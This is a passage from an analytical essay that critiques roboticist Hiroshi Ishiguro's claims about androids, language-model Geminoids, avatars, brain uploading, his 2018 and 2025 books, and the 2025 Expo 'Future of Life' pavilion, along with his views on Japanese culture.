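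Since then, researchers have begun to combine autonomous and teleoperated robots. The 2024 listening system is semi-autonomous and can prompt a human operator to take over. The 2026 work on noisy public places includes a setup in which an autonomous robot and a teleoperated one talk with the same person.

### A Geminoid with a language model

Ishiguro's group had to choose between a chatbot that could talk about anything and a script that handled a few topics well. Language models have largely removed the need to choose. Nautilus reports that Ishiguro has put his many books and interviews into his latest Geminoid, which gives conference lectures and teaches his classes at Osaka. He said that students like talking to it because it can answer any kind of question, and that it is now "more clever than me". De Mul once saw an advertisement promising that ERICA would soon be smarter than its readers.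 He concluded from the demonstration that this would happen on an evolutionary timescale, but in conversation it took about ten years.

This is a problem for Ishiguro's claim about desire. The Geminoid works out what a student is asking well enough to give a useful answer, and Ishiguro credits the language model, not a set of desires like ERICA's. So a machine needs to infer what people want, as he argued, but it can apparently use language without wanting anything itself. He could reply that answering questions is only a small part of conversation, and that a companion would need to care how the conversation went. But that would be an argument about companionship rather than language.

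The language model also makes the Geminoid less like Ishiguro in one respect, because it can answer questions he can't, however closely it imitates his way of speaking. He plans to work next on the ego, which he describes as a collection of the personalities a person has with family, students and colleagues. His team has already argued over whether an android of the novelist Natsume Sōseki, who was violent at home, should be violent too. Ishiguro proposed showing only Sōseki's good side, as a statue does, and admitted that they do not yet have the technology to reproduce a real personality.

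## Technology as part of the human being: from the 2018 book to 2025

Ishiguro's 2015 and 2021 books are mostly about machines becoming more like people, but he also believes that people are becoming more like machines. His early plan for a pavilion at the 2025 World Exposition in Osaka covered both changes, under the headings "life approaching the human from the machine" and "life approaching the machine from the human". The change in people is a recurring theme in two of his books for general readers, *僕がロボットをつくる理由* (2018) and *いのちの未来* (2025).

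### An animal plus technology

Ishiguro made the argument at length in a February 2017 talk, published in JST/CRDS's *CRDS/ATR Symposium on IT and New Humanity* (2018). He said that human beings can evolve through their genes or, far faster, through their technology. Improving our proteins would never get us to the Moon. Our ancestors appeared about five million years ago, and technology has developed faster and faster since farming began about 10,000 years ago. He said that, on the simplest definition, a human being is a monkey that uses tools, so there has never been a human being without technology. He expressed this as a formula, human = animal + technology, and guessed that technology now accounts for nine-tenths of what we do as human beings.

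He also thinks that nobody can stop the process, because our genes give us a mission to survive by extending our abilities. He considers the Luddites, who smashed machines during the Industrial Revolution, and China's Cultural Revolution insignificant in the long run. The main remaining limit is the living body. His slides include two ways beyond it: brain uploading, or moving the brain's activity into a computer, and a human being made partly of "technology (inorganic matter)".

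Ishiguro had already written in his 2014 column for computer scientists that technology replaces human abilities with machines, and concluded that machines would become more and more humanlike. By February 2017 he also thought that humans were becoming more like machines. He told TJF that month that without technology we would be "just a species of apes", and that with it we are "in the process of becoming robots".

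The formula is hard to fault as a description of how people live, but the argument built on it has several gaps. Chimpanzees and crows use tools too, so tool use separates us from other animals only by degree. The astronauts who went to the Moon took their organic bodies along in a spacecraft, so the example shows that we need technology around the body, not instead of it. Genes also have no mission, since natural selection simply keeps the ones that get copied, and a humanity without organic bodies would have no genes to copy.

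Ishiguro said that humans differ from other animals because "we can enhance humans through technologies", and gave vaccination as an example. The Nautilus interviewer objected in 2026 that we also perceive the world through our tools, and that a tool works like a spotlight, which brightens one part and leaves another unseen. Ishiguro replied, "That is evolution."

He has a point, since evolution also takes abilities away, as when cave fish lost their sight. But then he can't keep the word "enhance", because evolution is not directed at improvement. If technology is just more evolution, later humans may see less than we do or live worse. Kukita (2023), a philosopher in the ethics group of Ishiguro's own avatar project, gives the example of barbed wire in *Wheat and Pepper*. An American businessman invented it to keep livestock in. It was cheap and easy to install, so many farmers used it,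 and their fenced-in animals ate the land bare. States later used it to isolate and repress groups of people. Barbed wire extended the abilities of the people who put up the fence but reduced those of everyone behind it.

### From an artificial leg to an artificial brain

Ishiguro uses prostheses to connect using tools with giving up the body. If the body defined a human being, he told TJF, people without arms or legs would be only 90, 80 or 60 per cent human, and nobody believes that. He argued that engineers will learn to replace more and more parts, and that we would still call somebody human even if almost all of their body were mechanical. He compared insisting that a human must be made of flesh to the old habit of discriminating by skin colour.

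Ishiguro is right not to count arms and legs in what makes someone human, but the same reasoning rules out "animal plus technology" as a definition. If technology is nine-tenths of a human being, a hunter who owns a bow and a knife should be less human than an engineer in Osaka, and Ishiguro would surely reject that conclusion.

The argument also does not extend to replacing every part of a person. Someone who receives an artificial leg is still there to learn to walk on it, and every prosthesis so far has had a living brain to use it. Replacing the brain would remove what made the other replacements harmless. Ishiguro's own wording, "almost all", allows for this exception.

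Some people doubt even the earlier steps. Otsuka (2006), in *拡張する身体* ("The extending body"), a philosophy paper on cyborg technology, discusses the unease many people feel about altering the natural body. A heart may be only a pump physiologically, but it was also part of the one body that was the patient's own. Losing it is a real loss, though hardly a loss of humanity, and most patients would accept an artificial heart.

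A defender of Ishiguro could imagine surgeons replacing the brain one cell at a time with parts that do the same work. The patient would notice nothing at any stage, and it would be hard to say when the person had gone. This is a stronger argument than the one about legs, but it assumes that the only thing that matters about a brain cell is the work it does, which is what the two sides disagree about. Copying a brain into a computer is harder to defend, because the original person might still be alive afterwards, and there would then be two of them. Ishiguro already has a Geminoid that talks like him, but he speaks of it as someone else when he calls it cleverer than he is.

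The panel at the 2017 symposium split over the same point. Some thought the distinction between human and machine would disappear as implants for disabled people improved. Others held that human beings would keep rights of their own. But people with implants already have those rights, and recognizing them did not require deciding the status of an uploaded brain.

Ishiguro suggested to TJF that we might define a human being by "importance in a web of human relations" instead. That definition would cover a much-loved patient with a mechanical body, but also Matsukoroid, the television android that Matsuko grew fond of. It would give a person with no family or friends little claim to being human. Ishiguro still thinks that a mind needs a body, though not necessarily one of flesh. In the 2021 book he lists embodiment among the functions that a humanlike robot needs.

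### Clothes and work in the 2018 book

*僕がロボットをつくる理由* is the most accessible version of these ideas. It came out in March 2018 and has 168 pages, with illustrations by the manga artist Hisae Iwaoka. Its publisher, Sekaishisosha, lists six chapters, on eating, wearing, speaking, imagining, working and believing, and a closing one on designing yourself in the future. The first is called "The taste of technology". Ordinary activities suit Ishiguro's purpose because even readers who think of technology as something in a laboratory use it when they eat and dress.

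The chapter on wearing is titled "Functional beauty encompassing nudity", which groups the bare body with clothes. In the TJF interview the year before, Ishiguro said that if people wanted to be more like animals, they would get rid of their clothes, cameras, computers and concrete buildings and go back to the forest. Clothing is a good starting point because it does for us roughly what fur does for other animals, and no one feels less human for wearing a coat. Changing the body itself is then a small step. A comment by the writer Chikirin shows that the book describes how Ishiguro had his wrinkles removed to keep matching his android.

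However, a person who takes off a coat is still there without it. Wrinkle removal is harder to undo, but it also leaves a person who can regret it. An uploaded brain would have no such person underneath the technology. Readers can therefore agree with Ishiguro about coats and cosmetic surgery without accepting any claim about the end of the organic body.

The chapter on work is called "Evolving me and society". In his 2017 talk, Ishiguro had said that a century ago people started work once they could read and write. Now they spend about half their lives learning, and they produce more because they have cars and computers. He thinks that in another hundred years education will take up about 80 per cent of an average life, and many people will never work. Because robots will do the physical labour and handle simple conversations with customers, he expects that people will have time to ask what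 they are and that everybody will become a philosopher.

Ishiguro thinks that technology raises everyone's abilities, but that people who understand it gain much more. Because technology grows exponentially, he expects the gap in ability to do so too. On one of his slides, he calls this gap a cause of social unrest. He told the symposium that Google had offered a billion yen to a student whose paper had won a prize at a computer vision conference. He suspected that Japan would tax a winner-takes-all software industry very heavily, because people there like to help one another, and he imagined that social security would support the people who only study.

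Ishiguro should have taken this worry more seriously. If technology is part of what a person is, unequal access to it is worse than unequal pay, because only some people will be able to extend themselves. He also reassured his audience that Japan will need only half as many jobs because its population will halve in fifty years. But half the population will also need only half as much work done, so the share of people without work would stay the same.

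The four endorsements on the publisher's page are warm, but none takes up the claim that technology is part of the human being. The *Weekly Economist* of 26 June 2018 said that "the genius's one-of-a-kind view of the world" would inspire readers. The translator Mizuhito Kanehara found all Ishiguro's points surprising and enjoyable, the writer Hiromitsu Yoshikawa thought that junior high school students could read the book, and Chikirin liked the wrinkles. The publisher chose these lines to sell copies, but they do suggest that people read the book as a portrait of an unusual man.

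### Working through avatars

The avatar falls between the coat and the uploaded brain. Ishiguro uses the word for a robot or screen figure through which a person acts and speaks from elsewhere. *Cybernetic Avatar* (Ishiguro, Ueno and Tachibana, 2025) presents it as a medium that frees people from physical barriers and makes work more flexible. The book grew out of a project under Moonshot, a Japanese government research programme. By 2030 the project aims to have one person operate ten or more avatars on a task as quickly and accurately as a single avatar. By 2050 it aims to let anyone who wishes extend their physical, cognitive and perceptual abilities to the highest level.

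In his slides on the project, Ishiguro imagines two people living in 2050. One is a forty-year-old teacher in Hawaii. In the morning she travels the world anonymously through an avatar, and in the afternoon she teaches mathematics and physics to students everywhere. Her avatars handle about 80 per cent of the conversation on their own and leave the difficult explanations to her. The other is a seventy-year-old man in a Japanese village. He walks around the village in the morning, then guards buildings in Brazil, where it is night, by running many avatars with a few colleagues. When somebody makes him angry, a function called "moral computing" keeps his avatar polite.

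The guard is an attractive case for Ishiguro's view, because the technology gives an old man work he is proud of without altering his body. But the case also supports the Nautilus interviewer's objection, because the avatar extends the guard's reach while hiding part of him. The people in Brazil never see that he is angry. At the 2017 symposium a lawyer, Kobayashi, had warned of a "refined slavery" in which AI uses people. That warning may apply to the teacher whose avatars call on her for the remaining 20 per cent, since she could be seen as assisting them.

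### Inanimate by 2075

*いのちの未来*, which Nikkei published in May 2025, is Ishiguro's boldest statement of the argument. Its subtitle means "2075: humans become robots, and robots become humans". The publisher's summary in the National Diet Library's record begins, "In 50 years, humans return to inanimate matter." The pavilion's creative team edited the book, and its chapters cover the future of life, technology fifty years from now, the culture that will grow stronger, and the path from the past to the present.

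The pavilion, also called "Future of Life", was open from April to October 2025. Water ran down its black outer walls as a symbol of life. Uchiyama writes in *Future of Life* that visitors met about thirty robots and avatars in three zones. They first saw the history of objects that Japanese people have imbued with life since ancient times, then daily life fifty years ahead, and finally human beings as they might have evolved in 1,000 years. People elsewhere could look round through a robot on an "Avatar Rideshare Tour", according to ATR's *Take part in the Expo from all over the world!* (2025). ATR's researchers used all 184 days as a field experiment.

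Ishiguro's dates do not fit together easily:

| Where he gives it | Date or distance | What he expects |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 talk | 10 years | People work twice as much by using a robot double |
| 2017 talk | 100 years | Education fills most of an average life |
| 2017 talk | 1,000 years | Humans evolve beyond the limits of the living body |
| Avatar project | 2050 | People are free from limits of body, brain, space and time |
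| 2025 book | 2075 | Humans become robots and return to inanimate matter |
| Expo pavilion | 50 years | Humans live with androids and advanced products |
| Expo pavilion | 1,000 years | Visitors meet an evolved humanity |

In 2017 Ishiguro put the inorganic human being 1,000 years away, and joked that he could say whatever he liked about a time so distant because he would bear no responsibility. In 2025 he put it fifty years away, within the lifetime of his students. Robots did become more humanlike in those eight years, mainly because of language models, but nobody moved a human brain into a computer. The teacher and the guard of 2050 still eat lunch, which would leave twenty-five years for people to become inorganic.

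On a milder reading, people in 2075 will have many artificial parts and live much of their lives through avatars. That is believable, but such people would not be inanimate.

The pavilion's theme, "extending life", is also hard to reconcile with a book about returning to lifeless matter. Ishiguro told the magazine Discover Japan that human beings extend life through science and technology. The theme and the book are consistent only if *inochi*, "life", means more than biological life. The pavilion's first zone used the word in that broader sense, with a display that ran from prehistoric clay figures through Buddhist statues to androids, none of which was ever biologically alive. An uploaded human being might have *inochi* in the sense that a statue does, but most people who hope to go on living want more than that.

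In the 2017 talk, genes drove us on and we had no choice. *EXPO2025 大阪・関西万博 パビリオン・施設の紹介（No.2）*, a guide to the pavilion from the building research institute 日本建築総合試験所, gives Ishiguro's question as whether the future of humanity lies in designing the life we want to live. When the exhibition reopened in Tokyo in the summer of 2026, it had a new scene in which five androids discuss whether to live out a natural lifespan or continue as an android. Presenting this as a choice is better, because a person may reasonably refuse, but the discussion would have been fairer if it had included someone mortal.

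The fullest account of the Tokyo show is Happyell's *After the Expo*, by an Osaka YouTuber who went to the Expo more than a hundred times and counts the pavilion, where places were hard to reserve, among its three most moving. The writer admires how smoothly the androids move and how Momo, the android from 1,000 years in the future, comes closer when it detects a visitor's gaze. The writer was also moved by the prospect of humans and androids living together, a gentler future than the one in the book's summary, where humans turn into something else.

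### Does Japan draw no line?

Ishiguro believes that Japanese people accept all this more readily than Europeans do. He told Nautilus that Europeans believe in "human divinity" and set humans apart from nature, while the Japanese regard humans as part of nature and can feel humanity in many places, such as a shrine. In his view, the Japanese therefore "never hesitate to accept a new technology".

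Ishiguro explains this by geography rather than by religion, the usual explanation. At the 2017 symposium, he called this his island hypothesis. He argued that Japan had no immigrants or classes and hardly fought anyone before the First World War, so its people came to live like one family that includes the cat, the dog and the pot. He said that because they never needed to distinguish between one another, they did not learn to distinguish between people and things, and added that he might be something of a Japan supremacist.

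Ishiguro's account of Japanese history is wrong. Japan invaded Korea in the 1590s and fought China in 1894 and Russia in 1904, and for centuries it had a hereditary order with samurai near the top and outcasts at the bottom. Being an island country also does little to explain why Japan is known for androids, since New Zealand and Iceland are island countries too and are not known for them. Those two were the only countries ranked above Japan in 2010 on a peace index that Ishiguro cited.

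De Mul, the Dutch philosopher who visited Ishiguro's laboratory, also sees a difference, but he traces it to religion. In cultures shaped by Christianity, creating life is God's privilege, and people in Western stories who try it come to a bad end, from *Frankenstein* to *Ex Machina*. Japan's best-known fictional robot, Astro Boy, rescues people. In Shinto a mountain, a tree or a stone can be *kami*, a sacred power or spirit, so finding one in a robot is not strange. An android of the bodhisattva Kannon has preached at the Kodaiji temple in Kyoto since 2019. The historian Odori suggests that the Buddhist belief that even plants and land attain buddhahood makes it easier to see a buddha-nature in a machine.

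De Mul is more careful than Ishiguro about how far this goes. He warns against idealising the East, and says that anyone who treats East and West as absolute opposites is still thinking in the dualistic Western way. His evidence is mainly films, comics and religious customs, from which we can learn what stories people like but not whether they would let a robot care for a parent. Jennifer Robertson looks to more recent causes. According to a 2018 review of her book *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, national robotics policies shape Japanese society, while a "neo-traditionalist" society shapes the robots. If she is right, some of Japan's apparently ancient harmony with machines is the result of government planning.

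Ishiguro's own experience is evidence against the claim that people in Japan "never hesitate". His androids frightened Japanese children, Matsuko found Matsukoroid creepy, and few viewers bought crab from androids. He also designs with this hesitation in mind. He told TJF that he could not release a device meant to feel like holding someone's hand until 70 or 80 per cent of people responded well to it, and that it was only 10 or 20 per cent perfected.

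Western thinkers have also reached Ishiguro's conclusion without Shinto or growing up on an island. De Mul mentions Julien de La Mettrie, who published *Man a Machine* in 1748, and the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described people as moist robots. The argument from prostheses does not depend on Japanese culture, so readers outside Japan can judge it equally well.
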